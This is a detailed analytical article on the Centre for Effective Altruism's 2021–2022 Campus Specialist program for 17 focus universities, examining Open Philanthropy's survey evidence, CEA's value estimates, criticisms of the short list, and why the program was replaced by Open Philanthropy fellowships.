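- Organizers change students' careers, and don't merely meet students who would have made the same choices anyway.

CEA didn't lay the argument out like this. It depends on the premise that a few people's careers are worth much more than others', which CEA left mostly implicit. If graduates' careers varied little in value, ten recruits from a large state university would be worth about as much as ten from Harvard, and there would be little reason to focus on a short list.

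The premises also support a short list only if organizers are scarce. With enough good organizers, CEA could have placed one at every university where the likely results justified the salary. In 2021 it had full-time organizers in fewer than half of its priority locations, so it did need a way to decide where to place the next one.

In her endorsement for the launch, Zabel said that, from a longtermist perspective, top universities might be "the single best overall situation for EA outreach/recruitment that exists in the world". She knew of nowhere else that brought together so many extremely gifted people for so long at what seemed to her the critical age for adopting new values. She generally advised strong community-builders to do this work instead of earning to give, even if they could have donated more than $500,000 a year.

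CEA also quoted a memo by Buck Shlegeris, a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund and chief technology officer of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He thought there was an 80% chance that a student should spend at least the equivalent of a full year of their degree on organizing if they could organize, didn't hate the work, and attended a suitable university whose group had less than two full-time people's worth of effort. This advice depended on how neglected the group was, so it would have applied less to a university as CEA succeeded there.

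Jonathan Wai's research on the American elite, which 80,000 Hours had cited in 2016, gave some independent support to the premise about clustering. CEA wrote that hundreds of thousands of talented, ambitious and altruistic people were at the world's top universities, which seems too high. 80,000 Hours' earlier assumptions implied only about 60,000 socially concerned undergraduates at the top 20. Including graduate students would raise that total, but reaching CEA's number would still require a longer list of universities or a broad definition of "altruistic".

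### Whom Open Philanthropy surveyed

Open Philanthropy ran its invitation-only survey between September and November 2020. Eli Rose, a program associate there, designed it with Zabel. They asked advisers in fields such as AI safety research, biosecurity and community-building to recommend people who were doing, or might do, longtermist work and whose careers seemed especially valuable.

Advisers were supposed to recommend people they would spend at least a few hours a year helping. They were also supposed to be willing to give up a one-time donation of $150,000 to their second-favorite organization to keep each person from being shut out of the field. Zabel then adjusted the list using her own judgement and other people's. Some advisers worked at organizations the survey asked about, which Open Philanthropy acknowledged as a possible source of bias.

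Of the 242 people invited, 217 completed the survey, each for $200 or a donation of that size. Rose guessed that most of them took about three hours. So few people failed to respond that their absence can't have distorted the results much, so any serious bias must come from the choice of whom to invite.

Open Philanthropy also gave each respondent a secret weight for the expected value of their career, judged from a longtermist perspective. One person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with weights of 50. Most respondents received less than 100, and a few received far more. One adviser scored all 217 respondents, though they weren't familiar with everyone, and others corrected the scores where they disagreed. Rose stressed that this involved a lot of guesswork.

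The weights reflect a belief that a few people matter much more than others, so they can't be evidence for that belief. They do show that the belief was sincere, because Open Philanthropy made some effort to apply it to people it knew.

### Were students really more open?

Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or closely related ideas at an average age of about 21, with a median of 20. CEA cited the average as support for working at universities. This evidence is weaker than it seems because it covers only people who went on to get involved. To show that students are more open than 30-year-olds, Open Philanthropy would have needed to know how many people of each age had heard the ideas and ignored them. The movement had also aimed much of its outreach at students since 2011, so one would expect many of its members to have first heard of it as students.

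Rose also asked respondents what age would have been best for hearing about the ideas. The average answer was 16, and many wished they had known about them before choosing what to study. He suspected that some people were exaggerating how receptive they had been as teenagers, but he still took the answers as meaningful evidence for outreach in high schools. Anyone who uses this survey to decide when to recruit therefore has some reason to start before university.

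People who joined the wider movement were somewhat older. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that runs an open survey of effective altruists, found that the median respondent got involved at age 24. People usually hear about something before they get involved, so the two figures are compatible, but many respondents had probably joined after their undergraduate years.

The premise about openness is still plausible, because few students have a mortgage or a professional reputation to protect. CEA similarly called university the last time most people seriously consider so many careers.

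### How much credit did the groups get?

The survey listed 34 influences, such as organizations, books and discussion groups, and asked respondents how each had affected their ability to do good. Open Philanthropy gave an influence 1 "impact point" for each "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", an answer respondents could choose at most three times. Harmful influences lost points on the same scale. An influence's share of the credit was its points divided by the total. The weighted version multiplied each answer's points by the respondent's secret weight.

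Respondents named 66 local groups. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, divided the credit for groups as follows:

| Groups | Share of all group credit | Share after weighting by career value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-scoring groups of any kind | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at the top 15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

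CEA quoted the bottom row as 40 to 55%, following Rose's own summary. That range is a share of the credit given to groups. In Bergal and Zabel's 2022 post, Zabel wrote that respondents gave effective altruism groups only 6 to 7% of the credit they gave to all sources connected with the movement.

Multiplying the two figures gives the four universities' share of the whole if both use the same measure. Zabel didn't name hers, but it was probably impact points. She attributed two-thirds to three-quarters of the group credit to student groups, which fits the 64% and 76% in the table. Rose also considered the data too noisy to report individual groups by respondents' lists of their most important influences. Even if Zabel used impact points, the two measures differ slightly, because Rose adjusted 8 of 155 answers by hand when scoring individual groups.

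The product runs from 2.4% (6% of 40%) to about 3.9% (7% of 55%). The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard therefore together received roughly 3% of the credit that respondents gave to the movement's organizations, writings and communities, about as much as an average item on the list of 34. That is a good result for a few student societies with small budgets, but far less than the "half the impact" that the 40 to 55% might suggest.

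Groups ranked higher when respondents named influences themselves than when they were given a list. Open Philanthropy first asked respondents to name the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do, whether or not these were related to effective altruism. Groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours on the weighted versions of these unprompted measures, and fourth or seventh on the prompted ones. Rose couldn't say which kind of question was more accurate and recommended giving all the measures about equal weight.

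CEA's post used the unprompted answers to say that groups appeared most often among the biggest contributors, and impact points to say that four universities dominated. Both statements were accurate, but the unprompted ranking rested on few answers, with fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents naming the organization in third place.

### What ten careers would be worth

In a footnote, CEA estimated that each year of a Campus Specialist's work would create around $80 million of present value. It assumed that a Campus Centre would produce ten highly engaged graduates a year, and that each would create $2 million of additional value a year for 40 years. It applied a discount rate of 20%, so value counts for a sixth less with each year of delay.

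Ten people at $2 million each create $20 million a year. If the first $20 million arrives after one year, the present value is

$20 million × (1 − 1.2⁻⁴⁰) / 0.2 ≈ $100 million.

If the value starts a year later, the total is about $83 million, close to CEA's figure. The total depends heavily on the starting date but hardly at all on the length of the career, since the first ten years account for 84% of it at this discount rate.

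CEA said the true number would be lower, because some of these people would have found similar careers anyway. It expected this to reduce the impact "several-fold", and it also expected some delay before people did their most valuable work. It left both corrections out of its calculation. The table includes them, using three or five for "several-fold".

| Extra delay before the value starts | No adjustment | Divided by three | Divided by five |
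|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $33 million | $20 million |
| One year | $83 million | $28 million | $17 million |
| Three years | $58 million | $19 million | $12 million |
| Five years | $40 million | $13 million | $8 million |

Five years is a realistic delay for a second-year student who goes on to graduate school, and Rose found that 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were working on one. CEA's claim that a specialist could create "tens of millions" a year therefore holds in much of the table, but not when the delay is long and most recruits would have gone into similar work anyway.

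The other inputs are more doubtful. The $2 million seems to come from 80,000 Hours' rough estimate for someone in one of the most impactful roles. CEA applied it to highly engaged graduates, a group that by its own definition included people who had changed a career plan but might never get such a job. The figure of ten is also doubtful because one specialist could be credited with only part of a campus's total. CEA thought top campuses were producing eight to ten highly engaged people a year, before adjusting for those who would have become highly engaged anyway, but it was planning for a team of full-time staff at each Campus Centre.

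The Centre for Effective Altruism also had a less favorable result. In its 2020 review, it found three strong cases of influence from ten major grants. The Centre thought those grants were a bit less promising than its later ones, but three cases is still far from ten people per organizer per year.

Even that result would justify the spending if one accepts the $2 million figure. With a five-year delay, three people would be worth about $12 million, and all 30 of CEA's grants in 2019 cost under $900,000. But the calculation is hard to use in defense of a short list, because an organizer at almost any decent university could probably justify their cost. If an organizer costs $200,000 a year, including events and an office, and each person who truly changed course is worth about $4 million with the same delay, the organizer would need to find only one every twenty years.

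The calculation therefore supports paying organizers in general. To justify concentrating them, CEA needed to show that an organizer at Harvard would find many more such people than the same organizer at, say, a good state university, but it didn't estimate that ratio in its post. The survey was the closest thing to evidence on the question.

### Does the survey support a short list?

Open Philanthropy's advisers chose the respondents. Of these, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 44% had done so as undergraduates. In the open survey of the movement in 2019, about 15% had done so as undergraduates. Selective universities may produce more of the people who do the most valuable work. But the advisers were well-connected people in a movement that grew up around Oxford and the Bay Area, and they may have recommended more graduates of Oxford and Stanford because they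 knew more of them.

Weighting each person by the value of their career left the share who had been undergraduates at the top 15 universities at 44%. If those graduates were the most valuable people even within this sample, their share should have risen. This isn't conclusive, because everyone in the sample had already passed a high bar, but it gives no extra support to the view that the very best people come from the top 15.

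The sample made sense for Open Philanthropy's purpose, which was to learn where the people it would most like to support had come from. Its own advisers were reasonable judges of who those people were, though the results would be less useful to a donor who cared mainly about global poverty. Rose also pointed out in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the people Open Philanthropy most wanted to support are rare, so the 217 in the sample were probably a substantial fraction of them.

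The four universities may also have led because their groups were much older than most. Some groups at other top universities began in 2016 or later. Rose thought that most of the influence the survey captured dated from 2015 to 2018, partly because two to four years tended to pass between someone first hearing of the ideas and an adviser noticing them. A group founded in 2018 therefore had almost no chance to score. The weighting probably added to older groups' advantage, since people who had worked on longtermist projects for longer tended to receive higher weights. *EA Groups Survey 2020* covered 222 groups, with roughly 30 founded in each year since 2015, so many of the groups that respondents to the influence survey didn't name were probably too new.

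The table of group credit also complicates the case for a list based on selectivity. Apart from the four leaders, the top 15 universities had 8% of the weighted credit, while university groups outside the top 15 had 15%. About four points of that 15% belonged to Berkeley, which Rose's rankings left out but CEA's list included. Counting Berkeley with the top universities makes the two shares about equal. Without weighting, the eleven had 12% and the groups outside the top 15 had 8%. There are far more universities outside the top 15, so the eleven may still have done better per group. But the table mainly shows the success of four old groups, and the evidence that the next dozen selective universities were special is thin.

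About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, compared with 8% each for Oxford and Cambridge, which have more than twice as many undergraduates. An MIT undergraduate was about twice as likely to end up in the survey as one from Oxford or Cambridge. Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, while Harvard's and Stanford's were similar to Oxford's. Despite MIT's high rate, its group was not among those given the most credit.

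Rose thought there might be room for much more impact at places like MIT and Princeton. If MIT produced so many promising people with a weak group, a strong one could find many more. It's also possible that MIT students were reaching this work well without a strong group, and that the groups at Oxford and Harvard were getting credit for people who would have arrived anyway. The survey can't settle this, because it covered people who succeeded and contains almost nothing about those who lost interest or never started.

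Self-reported credit has its own weaknesses. Rose examined 50 respondents closely and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves, naming one influence among the most important in their lives and later ranking a different one above it. A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that running the group had drawn them in. That is a benefit of student groups, but CEA was promoting a different one, in which an organizer changes other people's careers.

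CEA used the same reasoning on a smaller point in its post. As evidence that organizing builds useful skills, it listed former organizers who now had good positions. A commenter named Michael agreed with the conclusion but said the list didn't show that organizing had caused their success. CEA accepted the point and planned to revise the passage. The objection is more serious for the survey, because much more depended on whether the causal claim was right.

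Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, an open survey, suggests that groups also matter to people whom Open Philanthropy didn't choose. In it, 25.6% of respondents named effective altruism groups among the largest influences on their ability to do good, behind personal contacts, the 80,000 Hours website and GiveWell. This supports having groups but doesn't help in deciding where to put them.

The backers' best reply is that groups at equally famous universities received very different amounts of credit. The amounts should have been similar if talented students found their own way, or if advisers merely favored graduates of famous universities. Zabel concluded that moderate differences in the quality of organizers could greatly affect how many promising people a group helped. She thought paying an organizer $35 an hour instead of $20 would be justified if it raised the chance of a very strong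 group, instead of a median one, by even five percentage points.

This is a good reply to the claim that groups do nothing. The groups' different ages explain some of the variation, as Rose acknowledged, but Stanford's history suggests that organizers explain some of it too, since the group collapsed and recovered while the kind of students around it stayed much the same. The reply supports the case for paid staff less well, because most of the influence in the survey came before CEA's first grants could have had much effect. Volunteers therefore probably deserve most of the credit for the four groups' influence.

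It also concerns differences among selective universities, so it doesn't show how an excellent organizer would do somewhere less selective. CEA could have tested this by placing a few of its best recruits at good universities off the list and comparing the results after several years. Instead, it offered Campus Specialist posts only at its focus universities.

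## How did the Campus Specialist program of 2021 work?

Campus Specialists were to build up the student groups at CEA's focus universities, with help from paid student interns and volunteers. CEA offered them two years of full-time employment and hoped they would turn at least a dozen groups into staffed "Campus Centres" by 2024. It wanted most new specialists to start by June 2022 but closed the program at about that time, so it never properly tested most of its plans.

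### The terms of the job

CEA designed the job partly to fix problems with the Community Building Grants. In the launch post, CEA admitted that it had never had a clear strategy for what university groups should achieve, or a regular way of sharing good ideas between groups. One-year grants had also upset some organizers, who feared losing their income and a meaningful career if they didn't meet "certain opaque standards". Organizers found the role hard to explain to people outside the movement, and it carried less prestige than CEA thought it deserved. CEA apologized for these mistakes.

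A specialist with no work experience would start on $66,900 to $80,000 in the United States, depending on location, or £42,200 to £46,300 in Britain. The American figures were about twice the living allowance in the 2018 grants. The job also came with health insurance, 25 days of paid vacation and £2,000 a year for training, according to CEA's job description, *Campus Specialist*.

CEA guaranteed two years of employment but asked the specialist to commit to only one academic year. It could still dismiss someone who performed badly, but would then pay them six months' salary. The job was still much more secure than the early grants.

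Specialists could spend 30% of their hours on other projects, such as research, graduate school applications, a trial at another organization or a startup. This probably made the job easier to accept for people who saw organizing as a detour from another career. But a specialist who used the full allowance would spend only about three and a half days a week on the campus, so two specialists would equal about 1.4 full-time organizers.

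The specialist would write a strategic plan for the university, manage the interns and volunteers, ask students what they thought of the group's programs, and try out new ones. An adviser at CEA would give regular feedback. CEA also wanted data from each campus so that it could repeat successful experiments at potentially hundreds of other groups. Specialists who did very well could become Campus Directors, who would earn more and hire their own full-time staff.

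CEA allowed specialists to work entirely on one cause, such as animal welfare or existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), instead of running a conventional effective altruism group. In its launch post, CEA suggested an AI safety and machine learning bootcamp for some campuses and a fellowship for future development economists for others.

CEA thought the job especially suited students and recent graduates. Someone who had just left a university would know which professors were friendly, which other student societies might cooperate, and how to explain the ideas to people there. CEA also told applicants that within three years they could be leading a large team and managing a multi-million-dollar budget. Knowing a campus well would prepare them for the first year but much less for the third, and CEA was relying on its advisers to provide the rest of the preparation.

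A commenter, Vaidehi, asked about the downsides. CEA staff replied that the job would be a poor fit for people who wanted a lot of structure or disliked talking about the ideas, and that a specialist might crowd out someone better. They added that anyone who expected a decisive period within five to ten years, for instance because AI was advancing very fast, might doubt that recruiting students would help soon enough. They thought the job could still be a good choice for someone who expected it in 15 to 20 years.

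Students who hadn't graduated could apply for a paid Campus Specialist Internship, with many of the same benefits. They could work part-time during their degree, or longer hours during a vacation or a semester off. Students could also apply for a summer position assisting their university's full-time specialist. The Centre for Effective Altruism already relied heavily on part-time organizers and expected part-time posts to lead to full-time ones.

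### What a Campus Centre would be

Each Campus Centre would have an office, a team of full-time staff, dozens of engaged students, and support for people with different skills and interests. CEA hoped that each centre would help at least eight people a year start careers working on the world's most important problems, so twelve centres would produce about 100 a year. CEA thought this very plausible, because a few groups were already on track and the basic activities only had to keep growing at the same pace.

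The target of eight was not clearly defined. In the launch post, CEA counted people who had begun a career, and the target applied to each centre with its whole team. In the comments, the program's hiring manager said each specialist should aim for eight people becoming "highly engaged", which a student could do by changing career plans. By CEA's count, the top campuses were already reaching that benchmark, so on the looser definition the aim was mainly to bring other universities up to their level.

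CEA also hoped that ambitious specialists would persuade universities to adopt a program for new students, or help professors include effective altruism in popular courses. It had some reason to care about courses. In a survey of American college students that CEA (2021) completed with Rethink Priorities early that year, 10 to 15% of respondents had heard of effective altruism, most commonly through a course. Hearing about an idea in a lecture may not change a student's career plans, but lecturers can reach students who would never visit a society's stall.

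The budgets would have been very large for student groups. The hiring manager was "pretty confident" that CEA would give a specialist $3 million a year in 2025 if the specialist had a good use for it, and thought a specialist probably would. Three million dollars was more than twice what CEA spent on its entire grants program in 2020. One group already wanted to spend about $1 million a year, though some of that would pay for online programs open to people elsewhere.

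He suggested scholarships, shared workspace for students, seed money for student projects, and salaries for a team of ten. Another possibility was a small weekly conference, which one group was already running for about 70 people. At the starting rates, ten American salaries would cost $669,000 to $800,000 before benefits, so most of a $3 million budget would have gone to other things.

Elliot, who helped to run a national group, asked whether spending millions on one campus would do more than community building in ten countries. The hiring manager replied that CEA also supported groups in at least ten countries. He thought the program should be compared with the least valuable spending the movement would otherwise make, and that some specialists would do better than that. This is a reasonable test of whether to spend the money at all. But passing it doesn't show that the third million at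 Stanford would achieve more than the first million at a good university in Zurich, and the case for a short list of universities depends on something like that.

A commenter from One for the World, a charity that encourages students to pledge part of their income to effective charities, supported the plan but feared that CEA would dwarf every other organization at the 17 universities, especially if the money favored longtermism. The commenter put the possible total at $17 million to $54 million a year. The program was also new and, as far as the commenter knew, had no track record, so an ineffective program could become the dominant one on a campus simply because it had the most money.

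### The 17 universities

CEA published the full list in 2021, when it announced that it would give university grants only to these places. A later edit to the announcement is dated 23 June.

| Location | Focus universities | Already on a CEA grant |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Brown, Caltech, Columbia, Georgetown, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford, Swarthmore, University of California, Berkeley, University of Chicago, University of Pennsylvania, Yale | Harvard, Stanford |
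| Britain | Cambridge, London School of Economics, Oxford | Cambridge, Oxford |
| Hong Kong | University of Hong Kong | None |

The list had hardly changed since December 2020, when it covered 19 groups at 16 universities. The only addition was Brown, which the Centre for Effective Altruism said it had added because of the group's "sustained strong track record". A good group could therefore get its university onto the list, at least if the university was already very selective.

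In its update for the third quarter of 2021, CEA described its main criterion, a record of influential graduates, more precisely as the expected influence of an average graduate. This favors small, selective institutions over large ones, which probably explains why Swarthmore, a liberal arts college with fewer than 2,000 students, made the list. The average is a sensible measure if an organizer can only talk to a limited number of students and can't tell in advance which are most promising, but it is less useful if the strongest students at a large university are easy to find.

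CEA didn't publish its scores, so outsiders couldn't see which universities had narrowly missed out. One reader suggested UCLA, Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins and Cornell, partly because of their strength in AI, and CEA staff promised to look into what those universities' graduates went on to do.

CEA chose cities and countries differently, picking 16 places, including Berlin, London and Sweden, because they already had the most highly engaged members. A reader named Mathias objected that these communities had grown large because they had capable organizers, and that Warsaw or Austin might gain more from CEA's help. CEA agreed that such places might have just as much potential, but wanted to put paid organizers in the big communities first. It was willing to choose universities for their potential, and listed Georgetown before the university had a group.

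Staffing was still thin when CEA launched the program. In the 2021–22 academic year, 13 of the 17 universities had funding for an organizer, up from six the year before. CEA had spent much of the summer looking for organizers. It had planned a retreat in the United States, a gathering in Britain and a remote summer program to attract more applications from focus universities (CEA 2021). It shared the credit with the Student Careers Team, which had also encouraged people to apply.

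But the 24 grants that CEA approved that quarter paid for the equivalent of only 7.4 full-time people, or less than a third of a post each on average. Staff thought each of the 17 universities could use at least two full-time organizers, which implies at least 34 in total. A dozen Campus Centres with full-time teams would therefore have required many more recruits, most of whom would have had to leave or postpone something else.

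### The accelerator for other universities

Groups that weren't on the list could still use CEA's basic support. In the third quarter of 2021, Jessica McCurdy, who had organized the Yale group, joined CEA to build a more structured program, the University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP). It helped two or three volunteers at any university start a group and get it through its first semester. CEA gave the volunteers templates, training, calls and funding, and the volunteers would run a stall at the club fair, introductory talks and an introductory course.

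Seven groups took part in the pilot, and CEA then planned to support about 20 the following semester. By the time it announced the end of its focus-university work in 2022, CEA had supported 32 groups through the accelerator in about six months, and users rated it 9.1 out of 10 on average. The rating is weak evidence that the groups changed anyone's career, because it came from volunteers who had just received free help, but it does suggest that CEA could cheaply provide many organizers at once with something they wanted.

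CEA ran the two programs on different principles. It thought it knew a reasonable way to start a new group and could teach it. It was still looking for the best ways to run its most advanced groups, so there it preferred to hire people who would experiment and to spend less time on standard materials.

It also gave the focus universities much more attention. They took up about half of the groups team's time but less than half of its grant money. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) hoped to support more than 200 universities altogether. In the third quarter of 2021, CEA had over 100 support calls with organizers at focus universities, about six per university, and about 65 calls in its general support for group leaders everywhere.

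The online courses had a wider reach. Over 600 people took part in CEA's first Virtual Programs in early 2021, and only 78 of them came from highly ranked university groups.

CEA kept the accelerator after the Campus Specialist program ended. In a later account of its strategy, it said that universities without groups still offered easy gains, and that it wanted to revive fading groups as well as found new ones. It also admitted that it had few programs for established groups, the groups Campus Specialists would have served.

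### Was the list too narrow?

Much of the discussion under the launch post was about the choice of universities. A German reader doubted that a group at a top university would clearly do more good than one at a mediocre one, arguing that German universities differ less from one another and that a university can be excellent in computer science and ordinary in everything else. Another reader replied that American universities are much more stratified, and that the most ambitious students go to the famous ones whatever they want to study.

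A third commenter pointed out that about a third of Nobel laureates earned their first degree outside the world's top 100 universities. The reply was that the other two-thirds came from 100 universities out of some 30,000. These figures are a good reason to prefer the top 100, but much weaker support for a list of 17.

The same commenter's other example, the honors college at Penn State, was a better objection to CEA's list. The college has about half as many undergraduates as Princeton, with similar test scores. An organizer there wouldn't have to search a large public university for the strongest students, because Penn State has already identified them. Others in the thread thought honors colleges would be good places for CEA to expand next.

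Another commenter worried that CEA was in effect setting a higher bar for students from most countries, because a talented German or French student is less likely to attend Oxford or Harvard than an equally talented British or American one. The list included no universities in Canada, Australia, Singapore or continental Europe. The commenter first said that world rankings were biased toward English-speaking countries, then mostly withdrew this after checking one of them, but the argument about where students enroll didn't depend on it.

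CEA staff replied by citing their selection criteria and their support for many other universities, and said they would probably extend the program if it succeeded. They planned to compare Campus Specialists with the accelerator by the number of highly engaged people each produced per full-time staff member, and expected the result to influence whether they expanded the list. The comparison would have been useful, but it couldn't have separated the effect of a famous university from that of a full-time organizer.

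Staff also thought the length of the list hardly mattered yet. Most focus universities had no specialist, and applicants didn't need to have attended one, so good candidates wouldn't run out of places to work. Placing specialists at universities they hadn't attended is hard to reconcile with the launch post, where CEA argued that young specialists were valuable because they knew their own university. Someone who had built a strong group in Norway and then moved to Yale would lose much of that advantage, and the Norwegian students might lose a good organizer. CEA wrote in the job description that current students would supply the local knowledge, which may well be true where a group already exists.

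Elliot had also asked whether hiring from a small set of places would leave CEA unrepresentative of the wider movement in a way that would be hard to reverse. The hiring manager's long reply didn't address this, and Elliot said so. Another staff member said that roughly 14 of CEA's 18 new full-time employees in the previous year had come through open applications. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that CEA hired its friends, but Elliot was more worried about which students the movement would recruit. Open hiring does little about that if the most intensive recruiting happens at 17 universities.

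### Other organizations on the same campuses

CEA was one of several organizations trying to reach the same students and organizers. Some worked closely with it, and a few had different goals.

| Organization | What it did |
|---|---|
| EA Infrastructure Fund | Considered applications for paid organizers, mainly from groups off CEA's list |
| Student Careers Team | Ran a summer program in Oxford for organizers in 2021 |
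| Global Challenges Project | Ran workshops for students |
| Lightcone | Hosted a winter retreat |
| Stanford and Cambridge groups | Offered programs to organizers at other universities |
| One for the World | Encouraged students to give to effective charities |
| Good Food Institute | Supported students interested in alternatives to meat |

The Infrastructure Fund mattered most to groups that CEA had left out. Shlegeris, whose memo on student organizing CEA quoted in the launch post, was the main person assessing their applications. According to CEA, the fund would usually ask for CEA's opinion and then decide independently, using roughly similar criteria. An excluded group could therefore be assessed again, but by people with a fairly similar idea of what a good group was.

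One commenter thought CEA should compare its results with those of the Good Food Institute, whose student resources the commenter considered better. CEA's hiring manager didn't know the institute's work well and thought the two organizations' goals might differ too much for a direct comparison. But McCurdy had already exchanged lessons and materials with the institute for the accelerator.

### Stanford and Georgetown before the program

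By 2020 the revived Stanford group had a paid organizer and separate programs for different causes, and was already doing much of what CEA would later ask of a Campus Centre. In August the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that buys equipment and hires help for university researchers, began a trial collaboration with the Stanford initiative on existential risk. In the last quarter, leaders from Stanford, Harvard and Yale attended strategy workshops arranged by CEA, and in December CEA held a call with its university grantees to agree on plans for 2021.

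The Stanford group was soon helping other universities too. In early 2021 its organizers worked with CEA and the Oxford group to set up online courses, and CEA wanted to use Stanford's remote course to help groups in London and Chicago that had too few organizers. CEA also encouraged the registration of a separate group at Stanford's law school, and a CEA staff member coordinated written guides to how the Stanford group and five others worked. With this much to do, one group could have used several full-time staff. The work with other universities also makes it harder to count the people the group influenced, because some of them studied elsewhere.

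CEA had also noticed that many students finished an introductory course and then did nothing further. It tested a careers workshop with four highly ranked groups. Participants rated the workshop 8 out of 10 for improving their existing plans, though CEA didn't report how many changed those plans. CEA also paid for a scheme at Brown and Harvard in which 30 students worked on projects such as a career guide to ending factory farming.

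Georgetown, by contrast, had no group. CEA considered it one of the most important universities without one and began looking for possible leaders through local members, 80,000 Hours and its own records. The Yale group then ran an online introductory course for Georgetown students. A professor whom CEA had contacted advertised it to a class, which brought in about five more people just before the deadline. Fifteen students took part, and CEA reported that ten of them, including the former student body president, were interested in helping the group grow. Three participants were interested in leading it.

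All of this took volunteers at Yale and some CEA staff time, but no full-time organizer at Georgetown, which suggests that starting a group at a selective university required fairly few resources. CEA's case for a specialist depended on what would happen once the first leaders graduated and someone had to find their successors.

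## Why did the focus-university program end in 2022, and what replaced it?

CEA ended the program mainly because its groups team was helping three very different kinds of group at once, and organizers at the focus universities valued other people's help more than CEA's. Open Philanthropy took over paying organizers and would pay them at any university, but it didn't take on the management CEA had promised.

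CEA announced the closure between 7 April and 4 August 2022. On 7 April, Rothman and Gledhill (2022), in *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update*, promised a separate post on the focus universities, and the closure announcement linked to their update. Bergal and Zabel started taking questions about the replacement on 4 August. CEA therefore made its decision months before FTX collapsed, while the movement had plenty of money. Zabel wrote in August that, because funding was abundant and people were scarce, cost-effectiveness wasn't always the most useful way to think about longtermist spending.

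### Three kinds of group at once

The head of CEA's groups team explained that over the previous year, the team had tried to support the focus universities, new groups at any university, and city and national groups in key places. The head had come to think the team should have served one of these well before adding the others.

Demand for basic support at the focus universities, such as funding, calls and retreats, had more than tripled in a year. In roughly the second half of 2021, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the team assessed over 50 funding applications, responded to 200 requests for calls and had 125 people at its retreats. CEA had caused some of this growth by spending the summer looking for new organizers. The team then had to hire people just to keep up with the services organizers now expected. Hiring took up much of the head's time, leaving too little to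 visit campuses and find out what organizers needed.

CEA was also slow to learn what worked. Hiring for a Campus Centre took six months, and staff needed at least a semester to learn whether a new way of measuring a group's progress was useful. CEA launched the Campus Specialist program in autumn 2021, so it had time for about one round of either before the program closed. The team's head thought it could have learned faster by interviewing organizers and testing rough versions of a service, as it began to do in 2022.

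The management CEA offered was a particular disappointment. Organizers had said they wanted more management and career stability before they would consider the work full-time, and the new job was popular with applicants. But weekly remote calls with a manager helped less than CEA had hoped. The head thought that someone who had run a very successful Campus Centre might be the right person to support advanced groups, and such people were only beginning to emerge. The program was meant to produce them, but it had not had time to do so when CEA needed their experience.

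CEA decided what to keep based on its record in each area and how many other organizations worked there. Its city and national grants looked good on both counts. It had helped with about ten hiring rounds in six months, and the grantees' net promoter score (the percentage who would warmly recommend a service minus the percentage who would not, on a scale from −100 to +100) had risen from +28 to +65. The accelerator for new university groups also had high ratings. In June, Lizka (2022) reported in *EA Organization Updates* that CEA was taking applications for the next round, which offered each group's main organizers a mentor and a stipend. CEA therefore still paid some students to organize, but only while their groups were new.

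CEA also worried that it appeared to "own" student groups, which might discourage others from trying something different. It thought there was some evidence that this had already happened at the focus universities, but didn't describe the evidence. The commenter from One for the World had raised a similar fear when the program launched, though mainly about the size of CEA's budgets. CEA can't have crowded everyone out, since organizers rated other people's help above CEA's. But it may have deterred people from starting projects, which would be hard to detect. The head now invited people to set up projects that competed directly with CEA's.

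### The January 2022 survey

In January 2022 CEA asked some full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate the help they had received on a scale from 1 to 7. At a summit for group organizers that month, it also surveyed organizers from focus universities with earlier-stage groups. The outside help included workshops, residencies and a winter retreat, as well as support from Zabel at Open Philanthropy and Shlegeris at the EA Infrastructure Fund.

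| Organizers | Average for CEA's help | Average for others' help | Total points, CEA | Total points, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford | 4.2 | 5.1 | 246 | 201 |
| Earlier-stage focus universities | 4.8 | 5.4 | 297 | 345 |

CEA summarized the results by saying its services were about 85% as valuable as the average service, but it gave reasons to doubt the comparison. In the survey of full-time organizers, it had divided its own help into 13 items and everyone else's into eight, which may have lowered the scores of individual CEA activities. An organizer who had liked only one of several CEA retreats would give the others low marks, while an outside organization might get a single score for everything it did. Some of CEA's retreats were also meant to excite less involved organizers, so people who already ran groups full-time would get less from them.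 CEA also thought a low average might be acceptable if each activity was very useful to a few people and easy for the rest to ignore.

The earlier-stage organizers' scores partly test the point about retreats, because these organizers were closer to the people CEA had in mind. They scored CEA higher, and the gap between CEA and the others narrowed from 0.9 to 0.6 but didn't close. The totals are less informative, as CEA acknowledged, because they depend on how many questions it asked about each provider.

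CEA didn't say how many people answered, but its totals imply at least five. A total of 246 points at an average of 4.2 implies about 59 ratings, and each person had only 13 items to rate. The figures for outside help give the same minimum. If there were exactly five people, one respondent scoring everything two points higher would have raised an average by 0.4, nearly half the gap. One reader asked CEA for the wording of a sample question and how it had introduced the scale, a reasonable request given how much depended on a difference of less than one point.

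The more detailed answers were probably more useful. Full-time organizers found calls with people outside CEA more helpful than calls with its staff, and they valued retreats and funding. Earlier-stage organizers preferred longer events, or events built around a narrow project, to CEA's short retreats. These answers fit CEA's doubts about its weekly calls. But they describe what organizers liked, and CEA didn't report whether the students in their groups had changed their plans.

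### Open Philanthropy's two fellowships

CEA referred organizers who wanted funding to two new Open Philanthropy programs, the University Organizer Fellowship and the Century Fellowship. They could still apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund for pay, and to CEA for group expenses. The table compares the new programs with the job they replaced.

| | Campus Specialist | University Organizer Fellowship | Century Fellowship |
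|---|---|---|---|
| Where | One of 17 focus universities | Any university | Anywhere, on or off campus |
| Starting pay in the United States | $66,900 to $80,000 | $60,000 to $95,000 full-time; $45,000 to $80,000 for undergraduates | From $100,000 |
| Money for a student group | Perhaps $3 million a year by 2025 | Commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year | $100,000 a year, with more on request |
| Help | An adviser at CEA | Referrals to other organizations | Advice from funders and founders; legal and tax help |

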